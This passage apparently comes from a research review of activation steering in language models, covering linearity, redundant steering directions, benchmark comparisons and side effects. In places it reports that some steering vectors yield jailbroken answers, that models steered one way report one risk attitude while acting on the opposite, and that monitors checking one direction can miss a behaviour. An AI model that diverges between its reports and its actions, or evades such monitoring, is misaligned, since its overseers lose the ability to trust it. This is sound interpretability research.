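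Hewitt, however, sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. The average of many activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

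I find only half of this reply convincing. How well a vector steers is weak evidence of whether the model's own activations move along it, and the hypothesis is mainly about those activations. It could hold for the activations that ordinary text produces but fail for vectors that gradient descent finds far from them. One could test this by measuring how far ordinary activations extend along Hewitt's direction, and whether they reach the four strengths.

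For steering, however, the counterexamples matter whether or not the vectors are natural, because a steering vector also produces activations the model wouldn't have reached on its own. A researcher can't assume that doubling a coefficient or adding two vectors will simply scale or combine their effects. Hewitt similarly concludes that the experiments don't rule out linear behaviour in some directions, but that linearity isn't dependable enough to replace a proper evaluation of each intervention.

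The consequences depend on how far the linearity assumption fails. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers wrote that most of their field could adapt with little change if features turned out to have several dimensions, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations weren't linear in the sense of scaling and addition.

Addition works for some pairs of directions. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report, and the two outcomes moved together as intended in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, the models reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. They had chosen directions that each affected mainly one outcome, and addition is most likely to work for such directions.

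### Hundreds of directions for one behaviour

Hewitt's first experiment links one direction to several behaviours. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) describe hundreds of perpendicular directions for a single behaviour in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*.

They used a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They started with a vector that made the model answer any request with Python code when added at layer 8. They then trained a new vector at layer 8 to produce the same average activation at layer 16 on a single prompt. After every training step, they removed any component of the new vector that lay along the vectors they already had. When training finished, they added the new vector to the list and trained another.

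Over 800 of the resulting vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python and occasionally in something like JavaScript. They worked on other prompts too. Later vectors in the series produced a mixture of jailbroken answers and refusals.

Perpendicular vectors may have the same effect partly because the later layers respond only to some combination of their components. If those layers respond only to the sum x₁ + x₂, for example, then (2, 0) and (0, 2) are perpendicular but have the same effect as (1, 1). Both are longer than (1, 1), and the new coding vectors were also much longer than the original. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shrank some of the new vectors to the original length, the model went back to refusing.

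But this explanation also predicts that averaging the vectors should work. The average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which is shorter than either and has exactly the same effect. In the real model, the average of the first 20 coding vectors produced an ordinary refusal, the average of the first three produced a jailbreak without code, and the average of two produced code only some of the time. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 22% as long as each of them, but in a linear system that wouldn't weaken the effect. The failure suggests, as Hewitt's second experiment does, that the model processes these vectors non-linearly, although the evidence is a handful of outputs from one small model.

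Goldman-Wetzler and Turner consider two explanations and are satisfied with neither. The model might store a common concept like code in many redundant directions, so that it can use whichever interferes least with everything else. They found far fewer vectors for rarer behaviours, such as answering as an alien species, which fits this explanation, but 800 copies seems excessive. The vectors might instead be adversarial, exploiting responses the model never uses on real text, and their length supports this. They suggest deciding between the two by having the model write code unsteered and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present.

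Venkatesh and Kurapath found a milder version of the same result with standard recipes. For five traits in two models, they compared the difference of means with a vector from principal component analysis. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects were similar. This is weaker evidence than the coding vectors provide, because two vectors will also score alike if neither has much effect. Their other test, which adds a random perpendicular vector of length one, is weaker still, because a random vector that small might have no effect on any model.

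### Does steering change what the model computes from?

Two edits can produce the same answer even if one changes a value that the model then works with and the other only pushes the output towards that answer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task that distinguishes these cases.

One experiment used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit, a 0 or 1 that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, the experiment edited the activation to hold the opposite value and left the written text unchanged.

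Suppose the written bit is 0 and the edit changes the internal value to 1. A model that works from the edited value should then write 0 if the next move flips the bit and 1 if the move leaves it unchanged. An edit that only makes the model more likely to write 1 can't produce both results.

Shih and colleagues changed the next move by adding a difference of means, restricted to 16 directions. The model's answer matched the edited move 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. In a Mistral model, the figures were 93% and 94%. A steering vector of the usual form can therefore change the information a model uses to compute its answer.

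They then tested whether ordinary steering does the same, using function vectors built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. In the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the target state 64% of the time, not far below the other edit's rate. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the hidden bit.

Shih and colleagues also ran tests on everyday tasks, with Qwen putting verbs into the past tense and Llama translating English into Spanish. They started from a prompt whose worked examples had the wrong answers, and tried to restore the right behaviour by editing the activations at the last token in one early layer. In the table, a score of 1 means the same effect as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at that layer and every later one.

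| Edit at a single layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the activations for the wrong and correct prompts. The full-size vectors were 77 times this distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. So the vectors worked without recreating the activation that the model has when it does the task by itself. That activation had almost no effect at this layer, probably because later layers still read the examples at earlier tokens.

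The two models also differed in how much the direction mattered. In Llama, other directions of the same length had little effect or a negative one. In Qwen, three other directions, one of them the function vector for a different task, worked slightly better than the intended vector, while a random direction reached 0.175. Testing only the intended vector in Qwen would not have revealed this.

Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. They also added their function vectors with coefficients of 15 and 10. CAA typically uses a coefficient near 1, which makes the added vector about the size of the average natural difference, so the change to the activations may be more ordinary. But CAA adds the vector at many tokens, and nobody has shown that the model then computes from the edited value.

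### Sufficiency and use

Successful steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change a behaviour, at the strength and on the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction without steering. For the model to use it, the activations must vary along the direction when the behaviour varies, and later layers must respond to that variation.

For example, suppose the later layers set the strength of a behaviour to

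s = x₁ + 0.1·x₂

and that in ordinary text x₁ ranges from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 0. Adding (2, 0) raises s by 2, and so does adding (0, 20). Both vectors are sufficient, but the model uses only the first coordinate. The vector that works through the unused coordinate has to be ten times as long, which is why an unusually large steering vector should make a researcher suspicious.

Removing a direction from unsteered runs tests more directly whether the model uses it. In the example, setting x₁ to zero eliminates the behaviour, while setting x₂ to zero changes nothing. But the test can miss a direction the model uses if other copies of the information remain, as may have happened with Ghosh's truth directions.

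If the aim is only to change the output, a vector just has to be sufficient to produce the behaviour, so any of the 800 coding vectors will do. That isn't enough for monitoring, because a safety team that checks for a behaviour along its steering vector will miss it if the model produces it through another direction. Kocielnik and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen. A vector built from descriptions of risk-taking would track how the model talks about risk, while the model's choices changed along a nearly perpendicular direction.

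## Which family works best when all are tested alike?

Almost every paper that introduces a steering method reports that the method beats earlier ones. These results are hard to combine, partly because researchers run different methods under the same name. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), as Li and colleagues designed it, adds vectors to a few selected attention heads. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, "ITI" means adding a probe's weights to the residual stream. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) applies both ITI and contrastive activation addition (CAA) to whole attention outputs, although CAA normally edits the residual stream.

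The amount of tuning differs too, and researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. In *REAL* (2025), ITI raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 26.9% to 32.9%, but cut Qwen2.5-7B's from 39.5% to 30.7%. A coefficient of zero would have avoided that loss, so the loss probably reflects the settings more than ITI itself.

The ranking of methods can change with the task. ODESteer moves an activation in several small steps, choosing a new direction at each one. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), ODESteer raised Gemma-2-2B's score for truthful and informative answers from 48.6% to 63.5%, while ITI left it at 47.5%. But when Yang and colleagues used ODESteer to make a Gemma model of the same size include a given topic in its answers, it had almost no effect.

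Papers also measure damage in different ways. Many use perplexity, assuming that broken text is hard to predict. Macocco and colleagues compared perplexity with a language model's fluency ratings across 48 combinations of model and method and found a rank correlation of zero. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is not fluent writing but is very easy to predict. The share of distinct words in a text tracked fluency much better, with a correlation of 0.81.

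### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared 12 ways of making a model's answers include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Arad and colleagues' Concept500 scores come from this benchmark. It uses two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and runs as follows for each concept:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that work the concept in, and the Gemma model itself writes 72 ordinary answers.
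2. Each method builds its intervention from these examples or a part of them.
3. The steered model answers ten everyday instructions at 14 different strengths. Half of the instructions serve to choose the best strength, and the other half supply the score.
4. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F).

The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

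O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the whole answer scores zero. If a method produces the concept in half its answers and ignores the instruction only in those answers, its average ratings could be 1, 1 and 2, but every answer would score zero because each one lacks the concept or ignores the instruction.

The table gives averages over two layers in each model. Detection is the chance that a text containing the concept gets a higher reading than one without it.

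| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank ReFT at four layers (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Single trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
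| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only on the language-modelling loss | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. That conclusion depends a little on their counting LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged. On one of the two concept sets for the smaller model, LoReFT scored slightly higher than prompting, 0.701 to 0.698, but in the 9B model prompting led by about 0.3. Prompting improved with model size, from about 0.71 to 1.07, whereas ReFT-r1 didn't improve.

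The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well. Choosing an SAE feature by how well it detects the concept made detection far better but steering very slightly worse. Both results fit the earlier evidence that detecting and steering require different directions.

Two aspects of the set-up probably hurt some methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma the negative ones, so a difference of means also picks up the difference between their styles. The concepts are automatic labels of SAE features, and Wu and colleagues say these labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. A poor label lowers the SAE's score even when the feature steers well.

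### SteerScope

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, which repeats the AxBench task with 23 methods and many more checks. It uses the same two Gemma-2 models and 72 contrast pairs per concept. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes both answers in each pair to the same instruction, which removes the mismatch in style.

One of its 15 metrics measures how strongly the concept appears. Eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, strict instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, jailbreak success and refusal of harmless requests. The other three measure transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

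Yang and colleagues combine the side effects by dividing each loss by the metric's range and taking the unweighted average. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 on the two-point scale counts as 0.2, and a fall in knowledge from 60% to 55% counts as 0.05.

The table shows changes from the unsteered model on English prompts, for 50 concepts. The first three columns of numbers are for the 9B model. PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's method with a trained strength for every token, RePS trains a vector on preferences, and HyperSteer uses a second network to generate the vector.

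| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain, 9B | Overall gain, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Fixed prompt template | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| PSR, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
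| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| AUSteer | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Steering has caught up with prompting on AxBench's measure. ReFT-r1 reached about 60% of prompting's score in 2025, and PSR at all layers now beats the tailored prompt by 12% to 15%. PSR still relies on prompting, though, because it learns by imitating a prompt's effect on the activations.

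Across all eleven side effects, however, PSR's average loss was 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger one, more than the tailored prompt's. Yang and colleagues tested every adjustable method across its range of strengths, and no activation method at any strength expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without doing more damage.

These results don't show that prompting is best overall. PSR expresses the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt but reduces output quality more, so the choice between them depends on how much a user cares about each. The prompt scores higher than difference of means, the probe and the SAE feature on concept, relevance and fluency.

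The result doesn't depend much on the weight given to each side effect. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven metrics, and in over 99.8% of them no method had both a stronger effect and less damage than the prompt. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, the figure was still 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. The result fits poorly with the ratings that Ostermann and colleagues compiled from the literature. They rate all three of their steering families as specific, meaning that the methods change little besides the target, and describe the evidence for prompting as mixed.

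Trained interventions generally had better trade-offs than untrained ones, but training didn't guarantee a good result. The vector trained only on the language-modelling loss gained 0.36 in the 2B model but only 0.06 in the 9B model, where the untrained difference of means gained far more.

The ranking partly reflects which layers the methods act on. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, because HyperSteer and single-layer PSR had used it. That is about halfway through the 9B model but more than three quarters of the way through the 2B model, which is late for a steering vector. In AxBench, the difference of means scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.18 at layer 20. The number of layers also matters. In the 2B model, all-layer PSR gained three times as much as single-layer PSR, with the same form and the same kind of training. A difference of means applied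 at one layer is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to how it is computed.

The probe's score may also be slightly too low. In the 9B model, the probe did best at strength 5, the largest tested, so a higher strength might have worked better.

AUSteer's failure is the most surprising, because Feng and colleagues reported that it beat ITI, CAA and SADI on a Gemma model of the same size. As in the music experiment, there may have been too little of the concept present for rescaling to amplify. SteerScope also limits AUSteer to ten coordinates and one strength for all concepts, while Feng and colleagues allowed up to 100 coordinates and tuned for each task. The benchmark shows that AUSteer is a poor way to introduce a topic, but it does not contradict AUSteer's results on questions with a right answer.

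Both benchmarks share a limitation that favours prompting. They test whether a model works a topic into its answer, which instruction-tuned models are trained to do when asked. Prompting can't make a model more truthful as readily, because the model may be unable to identify which of its answers are wrong.

### How much data each method needs, and whether it works in other languages

Yang and colleagues also rebuilt the interventions from as few as six examples per concept. The difference of means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their full effect, while all-layer PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data. HyperSteer has some advantage here because it trains one network on the combined examples for all the concepts.

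With 24 examples per concept, the difference of means improved the 9B model's overall score by only 0.21, compared with 0.91 for all-layer PSR and 1.06 for the tailored prompt, which needs no examples. In the 2B model, the difference of means gained 0.03, and that gain typically varied by 0.04 depending on the 24 examples used. LoRA was inconsistent, gaining 0.39 in the 2B model and 0.09 in the 9B model.

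For the language test, Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The table shows how much of the overall gain remained.

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 100% | 95% |
| PSR, all layers | 92% | 96% |
| LoRA | 92% | 94% |
| HyperSteer | 57% | 76% |
| Difference of means | 46% | 88% |

Steering usually still added the concept in the other languages. In the 2B model, the difference of means added as much of it as in English (0.31), but relevance fell more than twice as much (0.61, compared with 0.27 in English). In the 9B model, the linear probe's gain was 123% of its gain in English, though the English gain was small.

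A gate may help with this problem. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compares prompting, CAA and a gated method across languages. For steering towards deceptive answers, prompting averaged 90.4, CAA's constant vector 46.9 and the gated vector 88.2. In one language, the constant vector scored zero and the gated vector scored 87.4.

### Tests that include ITI and SADI

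Yang and colleagues catalogue ITI and SADI but test neither, and AxBench omits both. The best remaining comparisons are in papers that use ITI, CAA and SADI as baselines for a newer method. Researchers who propose a new method want it to win, but they have little reason to prefer one baseline over another.

Luo and colleagues' comparison, described alongside the masks, and *Steering When Necessary* (2025) are two of these. Their rankings differ on TruthfulQA. The scores below combine truthfulness and informativeness.

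| Method | Luo and colleagues | *Steering When Necessary* |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | 66.8 | 76.1 |
| CAA | 76.8 | 60.0 |
| SADI (heads) | 75.9 | 76.6 |

CAA ranks first in one comparison and last in the other. Only SADI does well in both, which is mild evidence that it is the safer choice for truthfulness. On six other multiple-choice tasks in *Steering When Necessary*, CAA averaged 66.8%, SADI 66.1% and ITI 65.8%. These differences are much too small to rank the three methods, and they don't reproduce the lead reported in the SADI paper.

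Methods with similar combined scores can also behave differently. ITI scored 76.1, with 94.5% of its answers truthful and 80.6% informative, while SADI scored 76.6, with 77.7% truthful and 98.5% informative. ITI seems to gain truthfulness partly by declining to answer, and Wang and colleagues, who developed IDEEA, describe "refusal collapse" as a typical failure of ITI. That behaviour might suit a medical service better than a trivia app.

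None of this shows how ITI or SADI compares with prompting across a broad set of side effects. Finding out would require running both methods in SteerScope, on its current tasks and on tasks where the answer is already latent in the input.

### What steering still offers

The benchmarks give no reason to steer a model towards a topic that one could simply ask for. There are better uses.

The clearest case where steering does better is suppression. Macocco and colleagues tested prompting, LoRA and three steering methods (ITI, CAA and Linear AcT, which maps one group's activations onto another's) on four models, each with and without instruction tuning. Prompting and LoRA were better at adding a concept, as in AxBench. But all three steering methods were better at stopping a model from continuing toxic text, often by a wide margin. A plausible reason is that a prompt full of toxic language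 can weaken the effect of an instruction not to use it, whereas a vector acts on every new token regardless of what the prompt contains.

However, they tried to remove only toxicity, and they used simple, unoptimised prompts. They also found that instruction-tuned models barely responded to steering towards a concept. That can't be true of all steering, since PSR strongly steers SteerScope's models, which are instruction-tuned. It may hold for untrained vectors, which do poorly in SteerScope too. Steering also weakened as the Qwen models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which is worrying for its use on much larger models.

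Adjustable strength is a second advantage, since it lets a developer go beyond what the tailored prompt achieves. For a very strong effect, the trained intervention can also reduce relevance less than the fixed template, which tells the model to mention the concept even if it makes no sense. In the 9B model, the template and all-layer PSR expressed the concept equally strongly, but relevance fell by 0.51 points with the template and 0.20 with PSR.

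Steering also adds no text to the context, so a user can't ask the model to repeat or ignore the steering vector, as people do with system prompts. This helps keep the instruction private, but it doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because other text can still weaken the vector's effect.

Simple vectors seem poor at eliciting toxic text that a model refuses to write when asked. In *Compositional Activation Steering*, a prompt asking for toxicity scored 0.4 on average, and CAA reached only 4.5. A steering method that could elicit refused behaviour would be useful for safety testing.

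### The families side by side

The table's ratings for efficacy and side effects come mainly from SteerScope, so "strong" means strong at bringing a topic into an answer. Neither benchmark measures run-time overhead, so the ratings in that column are inferred from the form of each edit. "Gap" marks families that neither benchmark tests.

| Family | Form | Data | Training | Cost at inference | Efficacy | Side effects |
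|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Constant vector | Contrast pairs | None | One addition | Weak for adding a topic, good against toxicity | Large for the effect |
| Probe's weights | Constant vector | Labelled examples | One classifier | One addition | Weak | Moderate |
| ITI | Constant vector at chosen heads | Labelled examples | One classifier per head | None if stored as a bias | Gap; mixed on TruthfulQA | Gap |
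| SADI | Rescaling by a mask | Contrast pairs, plus labelled examples for tuning | None | A few multiplications | Gap; good on TruthfulQA | Gap |
| AUSteer | Rescaling of single coordinates | As for SADI | None | A few multiplications | None | Almost none |
| On/off gate (CAST) | Vector added above or below a threshold | Contrast pairs for the vector and for the gate | None, but a search for the threshold | One comparison, sometimes one addition | Gap | Gap |
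| Trained gate (PSR) | Vector with a strength for each token | Answers written with a steering prompt | Gradient descent | One dot product and one addition per layer | Strongest with all layers | Worse than a tailored prompt, mild for the effect |
| Trained vector (RePS, ReFT-r1) | Constant vector | Wanted and unwanted answers | Gradient descent | One addition | Strong in the 9B model | Large loss of relevance |
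| LoReFT | Low-rank function of the activation | Wanted answers | Gradient descent | A few dot products per layer | Strong | Moderate |
| Hypernetwork (HyperSteer) | Vector written from a description | Examples of many concepts | One large run | A run of the second network | Strong in the 9B model | Moderate |
| SAE feature | Constant vector | Unlabelled text in bulk | The SAE itself | One addition | Weak | Large for the effect |
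| Neuron's output vector | Constant vector | Descriptions of neurons | None | One addition | Gap | Gap |
| Prompting | Text in the context | None | None | Extra tokens to process | Strong for adding a topic, weaker against toxicity | Smallest for the effect |
| LoRA | Low-rank change to the weights | Wanted answers | Gradient descent | None if merged into the weights | Fairly strong for adding a topic, weaker against toxicity | Moderate |

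## What does steering damage, and does its effect carry over?

A developer who uses a steering vector has to choose one layer and one coefficient, and accept how that setting changes the rest of the model's behaviour. In November 2026, Raj measured how far a model can be steered under that constraint. The experiments use contrastive activation addition (CAA) and the seven behaviours from the original CAA paper, in Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

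### A cap on lost accuracy

Raj chose the layer first, looking only at how strongly the vector moved the behaviour. The layers that won lie in a narrow band within each model:

| Model | Chosen layers | Position (0 = first layer, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11–13 of 32 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 12–16 of 32 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral | 13–15 of 32 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 | 17–19 of 28 | 0.63–0.70 |

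A researcher who carried the familiar "layer 13" over to Qwen would have steered too early.

With the layer fixed, Raj tried coefficients from −2 to 2 and kept the one with the largest effect that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy. The limit applied separately to three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a text). On each test, the largest loss in a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to be within the limit. If no useful coefficient qualified, Raj left the model unsteered. Raj then kept these settings unchanged and tested them all on new questions.

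Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions make 56 cases for each cap. A setting survived if it still moved the behaviour on the new questions and stayed within the cap on all three tests.

| Cap | Cases with a non-zero setting | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Steering's effect on behaviour usually carried over to new questions. On average, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones. At the 1-point cap, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 kept their accuracy.

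Part of that failure is statistical. If steering turned 2% of the answers on the 1,172 new science questions from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, accuracy wouldn't change, but the lower end of the interval would be about 1.1 points below zero, so the setting would fail. Picking the strongest coefficient that passes also favours settings that passed by luck. The 1-point row therefore overstates the damage, as Raj partly acknowledges. The procedure may also miss better settings because it chooses the layer without using the accuracy tests, and a layer with a slightly weaker effect could reduce accuracy less.

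### Damage outside the cap

The cap limits damage only on the tests it includes. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point cap on GSM8K's mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and rose more where the vector was longer relative to the residual stream.

The mathematics figure is rough. It comes from 64 questions, so one answer changes a setting's score by 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a fall that was clear on its own. All the settings used the same questions, so the average is less reliable than one from 56 separate tests.

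In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found much less damage to reasoning when they tested five steering methods on three models. Scores on science and expert-level questions changed by less than 2 points on average. Two differences in design could explain the gap. Their reasoning tests are multiple choice, whereas GSM8K needs a written solution, in which the vector acts on every token and one early mistake can make the final answer wrong. Their standard procedure also discards any setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions, which removes the most disruptive settings. If the first explanation is right, a cap based on multiple-choice tests will miss this kind of damage.

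### What three controls rule out

A vector might move a behaviour merely because it disturbs the model. To check, Raj compared each of the 109 distinct non-zero settings with 20 directions from each of three controls:

- *Random directions of the same length.* If CAA beats these, the size of the push can't be the whole explanation.
- *Label-shuffled vectors.* For each contrast pair, a coin flip decides which text counts as positive, and the usual recipe does the rest. If CAA beats these, the texts and the recipe alone aren't enough, and the labels matter.
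- *Random directions with matched disruption.* Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. This control adjusts each random direction's coefficient until its KL divergence on unrelated prompts is within 10% of CAA's. If CAA still wins, general disruption can't account for the effect.

CAA's average gain was 0.124, and each control averaged close to zero. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a control can change behaviour and still average close to zero. A random direction is as likely to push a behaviour up as down, so its effects cancel. A disturbance that always pushes the same way also cancels, because the average includes settings meant to raise the behaviour and others meant to lower it.

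A better test is how often CAA beat nearly all of the 20 vectors it was compared with. It exceeded the 97.5th percentile of random directions in 96% of settings, matched-disruption directions in 84%, and label-shuffled vectors in 72.5%.

### Is the effect specific to the vector?

The label-shuffled figure is the lowest, and *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) gives a reason that does not count against CAA. If 100 contrast pairs all have the same difference D, and coin flips reverse 45 of them, the average is 0.55D − 0.45D = 0.1D, and rescaling it to the original length gives D again. With 55 reversals, it gives −D. In this example, the shuffled control is therefore the steering vector itself with a random sign.

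Real differences agree only partly, so the overlap is partial too. Luo, Liang and Xuan show that the cosine between a shuffled vector and the real one has a standard deviation of roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the unit vector along the average difference, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't help. A is 1 when the pairs agree perfectly, which means that this control separates worst from the real vector exactly where the contrast pairs are most consistent.

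In one experiment, Qwen3-14B was steered with a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy and with 320 directions from each control. Every direction produced the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, about 0.1. The CAA vector changed the model's preference for the intended answer by an average of 4.23.

| Control | Cosine with the real vector is 0.5 or more | Effect at the 95th percentile | Beat the real vector |
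|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Label-shuffled | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The four winners were close copies of the real vector, with cosines to it between 0.80 and 0.93. Luo, Liang and Xuan had set a strict significance level of 0.01 in advance, and CAA did not meet it when compared with the shuffled vectors (corrected p = 0.016). They still count this as a failure, but recommend that anyone who uses this control also publish A and the cosines.

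The same 960 directions show how exact a steering vector needs to be. Those almost perpendicular to the real vector had 29% of its effect on average. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 to it (more than 70 degrees away) had 73%, and those with a cosine of 0.69 had 91%. Directions pointing nearly the opposite way reversed the effect. The vector's direction matters, but many quite different vectors would have worked almost as well. Outperforming random directions is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the model's representation of a concept.

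This curve comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo, Liang and Xuan worked it out after seeing the results. It also pools three kinds of direction that differ in more than their angle.

The second part of their full test checks whether the inputs that respond worst still do better under the real vector than under the controls. The sycophancy vector failed this against all three controls. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5, so at least seven inputs moved firmly the wrong way despite the large average. A vector for continuing English text in French passed this strict test in both Qwen and DeepSeek models, but a small departure from the test's statistical assumptions would have turned those passes into failures.

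### From multiple choice to written answers

Most of the evidence so far concerns which of two answers a model prefers. Raj also had the models write freely on 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, with the settings frozen under the 3-point cap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the target behaviour from 0 to 4 without being told which answers came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
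|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy steering carried over in both directions. Refusal steering could lower refusal but not raise it. Hallucination steering made the answers slightly worse in both directions, so it seems to have simply disrupted the model.

The change of format seems to have caused the hallucination result. Unfamiliar questions don't explain it, because the same settings moved the models' choices as intended on TruthfulQA's two-option questions in 7 of 8 combinations of model and direction, and those questions weren't used to build the vectors. A vector built at an answer letter may capture how a model picks between two finished statements, which may not determine how it writes a new one.

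The written test also makes steering look a little safer than it was, because Raj dropped prompts with unfinished answers before scoring, and a developer would count those answers as failures. Some steered Llama 3.1 answers did not finish within the 4,096-token limit, including 7 of 24 when Raj subtracted the refusal vector.

A vector that makes a model disagree with a mistaken user may have made the model more truthful or merely more contrary. Luo, Liang and Xuan distinguished the two using 64 facts, each put in two prompts, one where the user is wrong about it and one where the user is right. Their vectors raised the score for correcting the mistaken user in both models, under both ways of scoring the fixed answers. In three of those four tests, the vectors also lowered accuracy when the user was right. The usual sycophancy test includes only the mistaken user, so all four results would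 have looked like successes.

Three human raters then judged free-form answers about the same facts, and the ranking of the models reversed. With steering, DeepSeek answered mistaken users correctly 17 points more often, without a clear loss elsewhere, although it had failed both fixed-answer tests. Qwen had passed one of those tests, but its rate rose by under 2 points. Multiple-choice tests can therefore understate the effect on writing as well as overstate it. Luo, Liang and Xuan also tried an automatic judge, but it agreed too poorly with the raters to be relied on. That judge was a Gemma model, so its failure doesn't directly apply to Raj's judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Raj didn't check GPT-5.6 Sol against human raters.

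Another kind of damage appears in longer texts. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries in 13 models, quality fell in two stages as the coefficient grew. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, more often when steered for sentiment than for reading level. At higher coefficients, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models withstood higher coefficients. A relevance or fluency score could easily miss the first stage, because a summary with an invented happy ending can still be relevant and fluent.

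### Inputs that move the wrong way

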